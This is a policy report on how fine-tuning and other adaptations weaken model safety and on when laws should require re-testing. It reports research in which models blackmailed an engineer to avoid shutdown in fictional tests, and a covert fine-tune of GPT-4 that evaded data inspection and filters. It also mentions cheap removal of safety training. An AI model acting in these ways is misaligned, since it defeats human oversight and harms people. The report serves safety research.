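Other methods change the fine-tuned weights. In the *SafeTune* clinical example, SafeMerge blended the weights, layer by layer, with those of a safer version of the model. This took 4.3 seconds and raised the HarmBench refusal rate from 57.5% to 72.0%, about halfway back to the original 87.0%, without reducing medical accuracy. A cruder method at full strength cut the refusal rate to 13.5% and accuracy on the medical questions to 20.7%. A company that repairs a model would therefore have to test it again.

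The benefit also varies between models. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tried SafeLoRA, which restricts fine-tuning changes to those that fit the model's earlier safety training. For Llama-8B on maths, it reduced harmful answers from 6.9% to 3.2% and lowered accuracy by less than one point. For Qwen-8B on science questions, the most accurate SafeLoRA version gave harmful answers more often than ordinary fine-tuning (9.7% against 5.7%) and was slightly less accurate.

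Additional safety training can make an agent much less useful. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that one safety training program for agents cut Qwen3-4B's score on multi-step tool tasks from 64% to 17%. The program's developers had reported little loss of usefulness, but they had tested it on easier tasks.

### Safety training that carries over to new situations

Some developers are trying to make safety training work in situations it did not cover. Anthropic found that models from several companies, including its own Claude 4, sometimes took drastic actions in fictional tests, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traced Claude 4's behavior largely to gaps in its safety training, nearly all of which consisted of chats without tools. This explanation is consistent with the differences between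 chat and tool use that other researchers have measured.

Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the tests, and in which the assistant behaved well, reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Misbehaviour fell to about 3% when the answers in the examples also discussed ethical reasons.

The team then tried ordinary conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. These are quite unlike the tests because the assistant has no tools and no decision of its own to make. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of test-like examples, and the model trained on them did better on a separate automated audit. Anthropic warns that training directly on test-like cases is risky because it lowered the score on the test without reducing misbehaviour in the separate audits.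 A developer could therefore mislead its customers even if it reported such a score honestly.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on stories about AI behaving well and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvements from this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. But Anthropic ran that later training itself, so the result does not show that the improvements would survive a customer's fine-tuning.

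In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the intended behaviour before the usual safety training. They report that two models could then learn different values from identical safety examples, depending on which documents they had seen.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less success. Training on documents about misaligned AI made a model behave worse in tests that resembled the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning and did not carry over to more realistic chat and agent tests. Documents about well-behaved AI led to much the same scores on those realistic tests as documents about badly behaved AI. OpenAI calls these early results. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, and it is hard to tell which difference matters. Until someone finds out,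 a deployer has little basis for assuming that good behaviour in the developer's tests will extend to an unfamiliar use.

### What the size of a change predicts

The obvious measures of how much a modifier has changed a model are poor guides to how much re-testing the model needs.

Fine-tuning on more data does not necessarily weaken a model's safety training more. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that a Llama 3 model complied with 75.4% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. A version with extra safety training went from complying with none to complying with 59.6%. The lending assistant was trained on ten times as many examples, but its general refusal rate fell by only 4 points.

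The distance that the weights move is hardly a better predictor of changes in safety. Han and Takahashi measured how much each public fine-tune differed from its original, both in its weights and in the internal signal associated with refusal, and found that these differences were only weakly linked to the overall decline in its scores. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers a theoretical reason. Training on an unrelated task may at first move the weights in directions that don't affect safety, but the curvature of the training objective gradually bends their path towards directions that damage it.

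Longer training can make a model more or less safe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw harmful answers decline after the second pass through harmless data, while Schreiber and Goldstein saw emergent misalignment appear late in training. A modifier who adds documents or tools does not change the model's weights, but adding five paragraphs of Wikipedia made Llama-3-8B about 30 times more likely to give an unsafe answer.

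The content of the data is somewhat more informative. School maths did little damage in most of these experiments, while examples of bad advice did a lot. The original model's safety helps predict how models will rank after adaptation, but it doesn't reliably predict how much safety they will lose. An and colleagues found that the models that were safest without documents were mostly the safest with them. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that started out better aligned deteriorated more when trained on insecure code.

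The only dependable way to find out whether safety results still hold after a model is adapted is to test the adapted product. This is one reason for proposals to impose heavier legal duties when a model's behaviour changes. The tests also have to resemble the product's real use, because a chat test can miss unsafe tool calls and a general safety test can miss unfair lending.

### From small open models to frontier ones

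Most of the fine-tuning experiments used open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, which are small enough to train in dozens of versions. Frontier models are far larger, and the effect of size depends on the kind of adaptation.

Harmless fine-tuning seems to do less damage to larger models, though the evidence is thin. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found a lasting average loss only in their smallest model. Han and Takahashi tested four public versions of an 8-billion-weight Llama and four of a 27-billion-weight Qwen. Average safety fell by 2.3 points for the Qwen versions and rose by 1.4 for the Llama versions, although the Llama versions lost 8.4 points on resisting requests for help with cyberattacks.

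Emergent misalignment shows the opposite trend. Betley and colleagues found almost none in weaker recent models and much more in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. A modifier who tests a training dataset on a small, cheap model and sees no problem could still find that the same dataset misaligns a large one.

Stronger models, like small ones, became less safe when given documents or tools, but the extent varied by model. With safe documents, GPT-4o's rate of unsafe answers roughly tripled, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's stayed below 1%. Claude Opus 4.6 became moderately less safe with tools. The developer's training probably affects these results more than the model's size does.

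GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the best-known large models in the fine-tuning experiments, are well behind GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders may find it hard to repeat these experiments on newer closed models because OpenAI is ending self-serve fine-tuning. Customers can still add instructions, documents and tools to those models, and most teams that Pan and colleagues surveyed adapt models without training them. For these teams, the fine-tuning experiments are less relevant than those on documents and tools, few of which cover the models that companies are buying now.

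## Which changes should count as a modification

Few companies could afford a full set of safety tests after every edit to a prompt. A law that requires companies to test adapted products therefore needs a trigger, a rule for when a change requires a company to move from verification to full validation. A bad trigger can miss changes that make a product dangerous, or impose heavy duties on a company whose change did no harm.

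The rule for US laboratories is broad and covers any change that could affect a test's performance. For AI, the EU has one rule based on computing power and another based on purpose. California has a rule for the largest models, and researchers have proposed measuring how much a model's behaviour changes. These criteria lead to different duties, and a company can meet one without meeting the others.

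### Training compute

The AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, which normally means its developer. The Act does not state when a company that modifies the model becomes the provider of the new version. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's "indicative criterion" is whether the modifier used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

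For many language models, a company can estimate training compute as 6 × P × D, where P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Suppose a software company fine-tunes a 70-billion-weight model on 100 million tokens of clinical notes:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^8 = 4.2 × 10^19 operations

If the company cannot find out or estimate how much computing it took to train the original model, it uses a fixed threshold. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24, which is about 80,000 times what the company's fine-tuning used. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23, which is still about 800 times what the fine-tuning used.

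If the company does know the original figure, it can simply compare token counts, because the number of weights is the same in both calculations and cancels out. The company crosses the threshold only if it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the developer did. If the developer used 15 trillion tokens, the company would need more than 5 trillion, or five billion clinical notes at 1,000 tokens each. Repeated passes through the same notes count each time.

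The Commission had several reasons for setting the threshold so high. EU product law treats an altered product as new only after "important changes or overhauls", and the Commission thought that models should be treated similarly. Compute is also fairly easy to estimate, and the Commission accepts a 30% margin of error. A modifier that trains on this scale will probably have used a lot of new data, which makes the Act's duties on copyright and training data relevant. The original developer also could not reasonably have foreseen the effect on systemic risk. The threshold is a fraction of the original compute because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute, so a fixed number would have treated models of different sizes unequally.

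The European Commission says in its published answers to questions that the vast majority of developers should be able to build on existing models without excessive burden. In the guidelines, it acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, but it expects more to do so as companies use more computing power to modify models.

The rule will rarely burden a company needlessly, though it could if a company spent a great deal of computing on teaching an open model a minority language without making it more dangerous. The changes the rule misses are a much bigger problem. Fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 medical consultations cut its refusal rate by almost 30 points. If each consultation ran to 500 tokens, the total would be 4 million tokens, and fine-tuning on them would take about 7 × 10^16 operations, less than 1/400,000 of even the lower fixed threshold. New instructions,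 retrieved documents, tools and filters use no training compute at all.

The Commission's general standard is wider than its numerical criterion, so it could still decide that a modification that used little compute had significantly changed a model's systemic risk. Modifiers would find such a decision hard to predict. It is also unclear who counts as the modifier when a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's own service. The Commission says that control of the weights may be important in deciding this, so the developer might count as the modifier of its customer's version.

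The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) identifies two further gaps. When a modification falls below the threshold, neither the guidelines nor the Act specifies who must keep the model's documentation accurate. By implication, the original developer must, but the Act does not require a modifier to tell the developer what it changed. Orrick suggests that developers write reporting duties, audit rights and limits on fine-tuning into their contracts. This is harder for freely downloadable models, because a developer that restricts modification can lose the Act's open-source exemption.

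The guidelines also don't specify whether several small modifications count together. Orrick advises companies to keep a running total in case they do.

### Measured behaviour

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes looking directly at how much a modification changes what a model does. They wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, but it does not represent the Commission's position.

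One of their methods compares capability profiles. Testers estimate the model's level in each of four broad areas of cognitive ability, before and after the change, and add up the differences. If the levels were 4, 3, 5 and 4 before and 4, 4, 4.5 and 4 after, the differences would be 0, 1, 0.5 and 0, for a total of 1.5. A regulator could instead use the largest single difference, here 1. The researchers prefer the total because successive changes in the same direction add up, so a modifier that split one large change into several small ones would get the same total. This would help address the gap that Orrick found in the compute rule.

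Their other method compares the two versions' answers to individual multiple-choice questions. Two good models will often agree simply because both are right, so the measure corrects for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree by chance. Suppose both versions answer 80% of 1,000 four-option questions correctly and choose the same option on 900 of them. Unrelated models with those scores would agree about 65.3% of the time, since both would be right on 64% of the questions and would share a wrong answer on a little over 1%. The similarity is therefore (0.90 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.71. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the two versions agree no more often than unrelated models would. The full measure is more informative because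 it also uses the probability that each model assigns to each option.

The methods can give opposite results. In this example, a capability profile might show no change, because the overall score stayed at 80%. But if a modified model answered all the easier questions as before and also mastered a harder level, its profile could change a lot even though most of its individual answers stayed the same.

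Pacchiardi and colleagues favour capability profiles for legal purposes because the Act defines general-purpose models by the range of tasks they can do, and because the result of comparing individual answers depends heavily on which questions the tester picks. Those reasons are less convincing if the purpose is safety. Medical fine-tuning weakened Llama's refusals but hardly changed its exam score, so a capability profile might have missed the problem. The researchers recognise that a model's tendencies, and therefore its risks, can change while its capabilities stay the same, but they leave a profile of tendencies to future work.

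Because direct measurement takes effort, they also consider proxies, such as the modification's cost, the computing used, the amount and variety of data, or the number of weights changed. The Commission's one-third rule is a proxy of this kind. To validate a proxy, a regulator would apply one method of modification to several models at different strengths and check whether the strength predicts the change in their capability profiles. It would have to repeat this for each common method, because some forms of fine-tuning achieve more with the same computing. It also matters whether a modification adds or removes a skill, since adding one is much harder. The experiments on safety loss give little reason to expect that a simple proxy will work well.

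Pacchiardi and colleagues set no threshold for any of these measures. They consider the choice of threshold a policy and legal one, and they had no data on how many modified models each possible threshold would cover. Any threshold would have to be above zero, because even an unmodified model can give different answers when run twice.

A developer might try to avoid this problem by working out in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning could change its model, and ensuring that the model would still meet the rules. Customers could then fine-tune within that limit without taking on new duties, much as a laboratory can vary an incubation time within the manufacturer's permitted range. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique for doing this and doubt that anyone will develop one soon. In deep learning, there is no general guarantee of how new data will change a model before the model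 has processed it. If they are right, a developer cannot honestly promise that fine-tuning on any 100 million tokens will be safe.

A trigger based on behaviour is also circular, because the modifier has to test its model to find out whether testing is required. That is reasonable only if the initial test takes much less work than full validation. Pacchiardi and colleagues also treat prompts, scaffolding and tools as changes to the surrounding system rather than to the model, so their trigger would not cover most of the adaptation that companies do. A regulator could apply the same measurements to finished products, but would need different questions for each kind of product.

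### A change of purpose

The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software for recruitment or safety components in regulated products. Before selling one, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification" as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in that assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

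Under Article 25, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider if the system remains high-risk. A company also becomes the provider if it changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, in a way that makes it high-risk. The reasoning comes from product safety law, where the original maker has not examined the new hazard if someone takes a product outside its original risk assessment.

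CERRE gives the example of a company that licenses a general-purpose chat system and uses it to build a recruiting tool. The tool sends the system a job description and a batch of CVs, with a prompt template, and gets back a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company has not changed the weights, but it becomes the provider of a high-risk system because recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. A rule based on compute would not count this change as a modification.

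CERRE also describes a harder case, in which a company gives all its employees a general-purpose assistant. Some personnel staff use it to summarise CVs and compare candidates, though they still do the ranking themselves. It is unclear whether this makes the company a provider. If so, many ordinary employers could become providers of high-risk systems because of what a few employees do. Otherwise, a company could let an assistant shape its hiring decisions without assessing the assistant for that use.

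An agent's purpose is even harder to determine, because the agent might take over part of a hiring process while pursuing a broader task, without anyone having decided to use it for recruitment. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, draft Commission guidelines extend high-risk classification to agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. That would cover this case, but CERRE points out that Article 25 is poorly suited to deciding who is responsible for the result.

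For a system that is already high-risk, whether a change is substantial depends largely on what the original assessment covered. In CERRE's example, a retailer buys a tool to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also uses it to judge employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings, CERRE thinks the change is probably substantial. It is less sure if the retailer extends the tool to all job openings, retrains it on the latest year of applications, or lowers the shortlist cutoff through the vendor's own settings. By contrast, a US laboratory that changed a test's cutoff would have modified the test.

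A supplier can reduce the uncertainty by describing a wide range of future changes in its initial assessment. This also gives the supplier some control over which later changes count as modifications. CERRE calls this a strategic choice because it determines who must reassess the system later. CERRE also suggests that regulators could periodically review whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial change, though this would add to companies' work.

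General-purpose systems pose a more basic problem because they usually have no initial conformity assessment and no defined purpose. The test for substantial modification compares a system with an assessed baseline, so CERRE concludes that it cannot apply to them in the same way. A laboratory can compare its modified TSH test with the package insert, but a software company has only the developer's system card for comparison.

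None of the high-risk rules apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, they will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. A 2026 amendment postponed both dates, partly because the technical standards were late.

Companies are also waiting for the separate guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the value chain that the Commission promised in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. CERRE described them as forthcoming in June 2026, and neither seems to have appeared by early December. The Commission published the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on May 19 and took comments until July 23. That draft helps determine whether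 a change of purpose makes a system high-risk, but it helps much less with changes to a system that is already high-risk.

### "Substantially modified" models in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in 2025 and covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer. The company must itself use, or intend to use, that much computing, so adapting someone else's model is not enough to make it a frontier developer. The fine-tuning run in the clinical-notes example would fall short of the threshold by a factor of more than two million.

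A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report must give:

- the developer's website and a way for people to contact it;
- the model's release date;
- the languages it supports and the kinds of output it produces;
- its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use.

Large frontier developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates) must add a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. They must also describe how much outside evaluators were involved and what other steps they took under their published safety framework. A developer can put all of this in an ordinary system card.

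SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". A large developer's safety framework must explain how the company decides when a change is big enough to require a new report. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains this approach as a response to how fast AI changes. Lawmakers who act early may lock in ineffective rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed. The law therefore lets the companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and it gives government bodies the power to check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar legal frameworks.

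A developer that writes its own trigger for new reports can tailor it to its technology better than a legislature could. It can also set the trigger so high that major updates go out without a new report. Publishing the trigger gives outsiders a chance to object, though they may not know about an update that the developer considers minor. Unnecessary reports are a smaller problem, because a large developer can produce one cheaply compared with the cost of the model.

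The report would be somewhat useful to the software company that supplies a notes tool, for example by showing whether a new version supports the language of the hospital's notes. But the law defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A developer could therefore comply without measuring how often its model leaves a diagnosis out of a summary.

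### Six changes to the clinical-notes tool

Suppose the software company makes one of these changes to its notes tool:

- It rewrites the instructions to ask for shorter summaries.
- It retrieves similar past cases and adds them to the prompt.
- It connects a tool that lets the model enter draft prescriptions in the hospital's system.
- It fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens of notes.
- It offers the product for notes in Spanish, without further training.
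- It sells the same software for ranking emergency patients by urgency, which is called triage.

The table covers cases where the original tool is not high-risk under the AI Act and the company has not built its own frontier model.

| Change | Compute: one-third rule | Behaviour of the model: Pacchiardi and colleagues | Purpose: AI Act | SB 53 | Laboratory test: could affect performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
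| New instructions | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Retrieval | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Prescribing tool | No | No, unless the company also trains the model to use it | Probably, if it becomes a medical device that needs outside assessment | No | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | No | Depends on the measured change and the threshold | No | No | Yes |
| New language | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Use for triage | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |

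The laboratory test covers all six changes, while the one-third rule and SB 53 cover none. This is partly because the one-third rule and SB 53 concern the makers of models and largely address risks to society as a whole, so they were not designed to protect a hospital from bad summaries. Neither can therefore serve as the trigger for testing an application.

The purpose rule singles out triage, which the AI Act lists as a high-risk use. This seems right even though the software has not changed. A summary that omits a mild symptom may do little harm if a doctor is about to examine the patient. If the hospital uses the summary to decide who waits, the same omission could send a seriously ill person to the back of the queue. Laboratory rules take a similar approach when someone uses a diagnostic test for screening.

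The prescribing tool's classification is less certain because it depends on medical device law. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) reports that the draft interprets the relevant test broadly and would classify more AI in regulated products as high-risk than companies may have assumed. A company that added prescribing would probably be unwise to assume that its tool falls outside the high-risk category.

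The purpose rule would not cover retrieval, fine-tuning or the new language, although each could easily make the product less accurate or less safe. If the original tool were already high-risk, any of these changes could be a substantial modification, provided that the supplier had not planned for it and it affected compliance with, say, the Act's accuracy requirements. CERRE wants the promised guidelines to consider changes at every level of a system, including the model, data sources, tools, prompts, safeguards and human oversight. If the Commission follows that advice, the EU rule for high-risk systems will come much closer to the laboratory rule, though companies could still freely change products outside the high-risk category.

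### Whether the broad test would swamp small firms

Unlike a laboratory, which may run the same procedure for years, a small software company might rewrite its instructions every week. If doctors had to spend about 50 hours checking 300 summaries after each change, the company would need 2,600 hours of their time a year, more than one full-time job. Full validation would take even longer.

The word "could" also excludes fewer changes for a language model than for a laboratory test. A chemist can often explain why a new label on a bottle cannot affect a TSH result, but a programmer cannot be as confident that a new sentence in a prompt will leave every summary unchanged. Applied literally, the laboratory standard would count almost every edit as a modification. CERRE warns that such a broad reading of the AI Act would discourage companies from improving their products, and some of the improvements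 they put off would be safety fixes.

The company could save work by grouping its changes. If it made four releases a year and doctors reviewed 300 summaries for each, the reviews would take 200 hours a year, though customers would wait longer for corrections. The company could also use the broad test to decide when to run a quick comparison, and run full validation only when the comparison shows that a change matters. Doctors would concentrate on the summaries that had changed, as in a hospital's check of a new model version. If the diagnoses or medicines differed for 30 of 300 stored charts, doctors could read those summaries in 5 hours. Even with weekly changes, the reviews would then take 260 hours a year.

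Such a comparison would miss many rare faults, and the company would need separate prompts to check for harmful answers. It also works only when the product still does the same job. If the tool starts to write prescriptions or rank patients, there are no earlier prescriptions or rankings to compare with the new ones. The company should send these changes straight to full validation, along with any others that give the tool a new purpose or new power to act. For an edit to the instructions, it can usually start with the comparison.

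Suppliers could further reduce hospitals' evaluation work, much as the FDA does for laboratories when it clears one company's chemicals for use with another's instrument. The supplier of a notes tool could test several prompt templates and languages, then let hospitals choose among them with only a local check. This is more feasible than a promise about fine-tuning because the supplier can test each option on the finished product.

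Official lists of examples would also help companies that cannot afford much legal advice. CERRE cites EU guidance on medical devices, which includes a flowchart and examples of significant and non-significant software changes. CERRE suggests similar lists for AI, but warns that rigid criteria could quickly become outdated.

Experience in laboratories suggests that a broad trigger need not stop modification. In the cancer-gene study, most laboratories using approved tests had modified them, even though this required full validation. However, these were specialised laboratories, and the study did not count any that had considered a change and given up.

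Relief from application testing would be better based on what a product does and how many people it affects than on the size of the firm. SB 53 exempts developers with lower revenue from some of its reporting, but exempting small firms from application testing altogether would work badly, because a company with three employees can supply hundreds of hospitals.

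## Who can carry out full validation of a modified model

A laboratory that modifies a test knows which properties it has to establish, and its director must be qualified to approve the results. A software company that fine-tunes a model on clinical notes has no list of properties to establish, and it may employ nobody who has ever tested a model for safety. If a rule required full validation, the company would have to work out what to test and who could do it.

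### What full validation would contain

The company could begin by repeating the developer's safety tests on both the original model and the fine-tuned one. Comparing its own score with the one in the system card wouldn't be enough, because scores vary with the settings and the grader. Both versions should answer the same prompts, with the product's usual instructions, documents and tools. The company also needs enough prompts to detect a drop in safety. If the original refuses 87% of harmful requests and the fine-tuned model refuses 77%, the company would find a statistically significant drop less than half the time with 100 prompts and about 96% of the time with 400.

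The company would then test the new use with the same checks a hospital would run on an unmodified tool, such as counting omissions and trying very long charts. It has no supplier's claim to confirm, so it has to decide with doctors how many missed diagnoses are tolerable, much as a laboratory's director and clinical consultant set the standard for an in-house test. Reviewing 300 summaries at 10 minutes each takes 50 hours. Grading the original model's summaries of the same charts would roughly double that time, but it would show whether the fine-tuning had helped.

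The hardest part is looking for changes unrelated to summaries. The company should ask about other subjects and format some of the questions like clinical notes, because Betley and colleagues found more misalignment when a question resembled the training data. It should also test whether the model carries out harmful requests when it has tools. No set of questions can cover everything, because fine-tuning could change a model's answers on almost any subject. A chemist validating a blood test, by contrast, can work through the substances known to interfere with it.

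| Part of the work | What the company can do | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and other safeguards | Run public test sets on both versions | The original model; the developer's private prompts |
| Dangerous capabilities | Very little | Biologists and security specialists; restricted questions; a version of the model that no longer refuses |
| Summarising notes | Nearly everything, with a hospital's charts and doctors | The developer's information on input limits and known faults |
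| Changes outside the job | Ask unrelated questions, some of them formatted like notes | Researchers who study model behaviour; the original's training history |

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the material that a test for dangerous capabilities can require. For one biology test, OpenAI asked PhD scientists to write out laboratory procedures that they had used themselves and that nobody could find online. The scientists wrote three troubleshooting questions for each of 52 procedures, and 12 independent experts answered one question per procedure so that OpenAI could compare the model with people. A company that makes a notes tool could not put together such a test, and OpenAI could not publish the questions for it to use without spoiling the test.

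Staffing rules for validating a modified model are much weaker than those for laboratories, where modifying a moderate-complexity test triggers requirements for a general supervisor and different staff qualifications. Article 4 of the AI Act may be the nearest EU parallel. The 2024 text, which Hacker and Holweg discuss in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, requires companies to ensure "AI literacy" among their staff but does not specify a post or qualification. The Act will also require deployers of high-risk systems to assign human oversight to competent, trained people, though overseeing a system in use is a different job from validating it. Williams and colleagues list six kinds of duty that a law could place on modifiers, from registration to testing, but none sets qualifications for testers.

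### What companies that build on existing models do about safety

Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people who build software on existing models and surveyed another 86 for *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*. Fourteen of the 16 interviewees described some form of safety testing, but its depth varied greatly. One picked some questions at random and checked whether the answers were safe. Another scored answers automatically and sent the low-scoring ones to human reviewers.

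Only five of the 16 mentioned studying information about the model they were building on, and three mentioned examining datasets. Eight relied on the companies that developed the models to follow safety practices. In the survey, 16% of respondents gave low priority to testing for problems with the model's own behaviour, and 27% gave low priority to testing for misuse.

Many respondents lacked the means to do more. Some 83% agreed that a shortage of staff was a problem, 74% said the same about a shortage of money and time, and 85% about a lack of benchmarks. One interviewee said, "There is no metric to decide if the model is safe enough."

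These answers may overstate how good current practice is, because the survey respondents were describing their own habits. But almost half of them had only one or two years of deep learning experience, and only 9% described safety-critical systems, so companies that supply hospitals may do better than average.

Gao and colleagues also sorted 874 reports in a public database of AI incidents. About half involved unreliable output, and 31% involved irresponsible or unintended use, although the survey respondents had rated this the least important of eight concerns. The reports cover AI of all kinds, so they don't show how often a modification was to blame. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases of harm from modified models. They suggest that the link between modification and harm is hard to prove, and that journalists focus on the misuse and seldom report whether anyone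 had altered the model.

### Whom Williams and colleagues would regulate

Williams and colleagues are mainly concerned with severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A modification can raise these risks, even unintentionally, by weakening a model's safeguards or making it more capable. In the work they cite on improving models after training, fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Williams and colleagues consider three policies.

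1. A government could regulate modifiers directly. It could then act against a dangerous modification itself, and well-meaning companies would know what to do. But modifiers are numerous and often small, and some lack the access or information to find the risks they have created. Some might leave the market, and others might ignore the rules because they expect nobody to check.

2. A government could make developers responsible for reducing the risks of modification. Developers could have to test how changes might make a model more dangerous, vet and monitor customers, forbid some changes, or leave "buffers" (safety margins that allow for likely modifications). This affects fewer and richer companies, several of which already do some of it. But developers can't predict every change, and they might forbid too much or keep customers' conversations for long periods. The regulator could not act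 directly against a reckless modifier, and many of the measures are impractical once anyone can download the weights.

3. A government could pass no new rules, and instead publish voluntary guidance or clarify how the law on negligence applies. This is cheap and flexible. However, companies can ignore guidance, and a person harmed by a model may struggle to prove who was careless.

Under one proposal, governments would start with guidance and, once they regulate developers, require those developers to consider modifications to their models in their risk assessments. They would add duties for modifiers only where modifiers could still raise risk to an unacceptable level. This order keeps the number of regulated companies small until there is evidence that it needs to grow.

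They also sketch what the later duties might look like. A modifier would be covered only if the original model was already regulated and the modifier had either knowingly made significant changes to the safeguards or had another reason to believe that the risk might have become unacceptable, such as a warning from the developer or heavy use of computing power. It would then register with the authorities and show either that the risk remained acceptable or that it had dealt with the problem. It might do so by showing that the developer's "safety case", the structured argument and evidence that the model is safe enough, still held after the change.

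The notes company would probably fall outside these duties. Williams and colleagues suggest a computing threshold of perhaps 10% of the one that defines regulated models. If that were 10% of 10^25 operations, the threshold would be about 24,000 times the computing used in the company's fine-tuning run. The company also wouldn't have knowingly altered any safeguards. Its model might refuse far fewer harmful requests than before, but without testing for this, the company would have no reason to think anything was wrong. A short compulsory test would solve this problem, at least for companies that change the weights.

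### Testing by the modifier or on the developer's service

A modifier that tests alone does as much of the validation as it can and accepts the gaps. Computing is a small part of the cost. Asking two versions of a model 400 questions five times each produces 4,000 answers, which software can collect and grade, but the doctors' reviews could take 100 hours.

*SafeTune* measured a clinical model's refusals before and after fine-tuning, applied a repair and tested again. A competent software company could do the same, but it could not check whether the model had become more useful to someone building a weapon, and it might not think to look for the broader changes that Betley and colleagues found.

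Downloaded weights make testing easier for a careful modifier, which can keep the original model and compare the modified version against it at any time, but they also make careless or malicious modifiers harder to stop. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that nothing ensures that anyone evaluates modified versions of a public model before people use them. It cites studies in which researchers removed a model's safety training with a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars of computing.

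When customers fine-tune a model on the developer's own service, the developer can test each customised version before releasing it to them. It has the original model, the private prompts and the specialist staff. It can inspect the training data, run the same automated tests on every version and withdraw a model that fails. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, a developer can detect and revoke harmful fine-tuning on its own service, but can do neither once it has published the weights.

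A developer could run the automated part of validation for a very large number of customers. If each of the 18,000 organisations that used Microsoft's service for OpenAI models in late 2023 had one customised model, asking each model 400 questions would produce 7.2 million answers, which computers could manage. But if doctors or other experts spent 50 hours on each customer's application, the work would take 900,000 hours, or about 500 people working full time for a year. The developer can therefore take over the general safety tests but not the tests of each use. To test each use, it would also need to know what instructions and tools the customer planned to add, and a hospital may not want the developer to read its notes.

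Inspection can also fail. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's service to act on harmful instructions, evading both the inspection of training data and the filters on inputs and outputs. Betley and colleagues also used the service to produce their misaligned versions of GPT-4o, so whatever checks OpenAI had at the time did not stop them. Inspection is becoming less relevant at OpenAI, which is closing self-serve fine-tuning, and it offers no protection once a modifier has its own copy of the weights.

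### Joint testing of the original and modified models

Hacker and Holweg, a lawyer and a management researcher, propose dividing the testing between the original developer and the company that modifies the model. The developer would test the original model on standard benchmarks and publish the results. The modifier would repeat those tests on its own version, add tests for the intended use, and analyse the differences. The developer would also share information with the modifier, or at least keep the original model available.

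The comparison would also help decide who is responsible for a fault. In one of their examples, a company adapts a model into a chatbot that assesses whether people qualify for car insurance, and it discriminates against some applicants. If the original model discriminates in the same way, its developer is responsible. If only the adapted version does, they attribute the fault to the company's training data. The developer and the company can both be liable to the injured person if the modification made an existing fault worse.

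Hacker and Holweg suggest a voluntary archive of original models so that such comparisons are possible years later. Each model would take up a few gigabytes to a few terabytes, which is feasible. A new law could then presume that a developer without an archived copy was at fault, unless the developer could show that its original model did not produce the harmful output.

Joint testing uses each company's knowledge sensibly, and the developer's benchmark results could serve every customer. But it remains a proposal, and Hacker and Holweg report no trial or costs. Developers would also have to release enough of their prompts and grading methods for others to repeat the tests. Repeating them would be easiest for a modifier that downloaded the weights, because it has both the original and the modified model, and hardest for one using a hosted model that the developer is about to retire.

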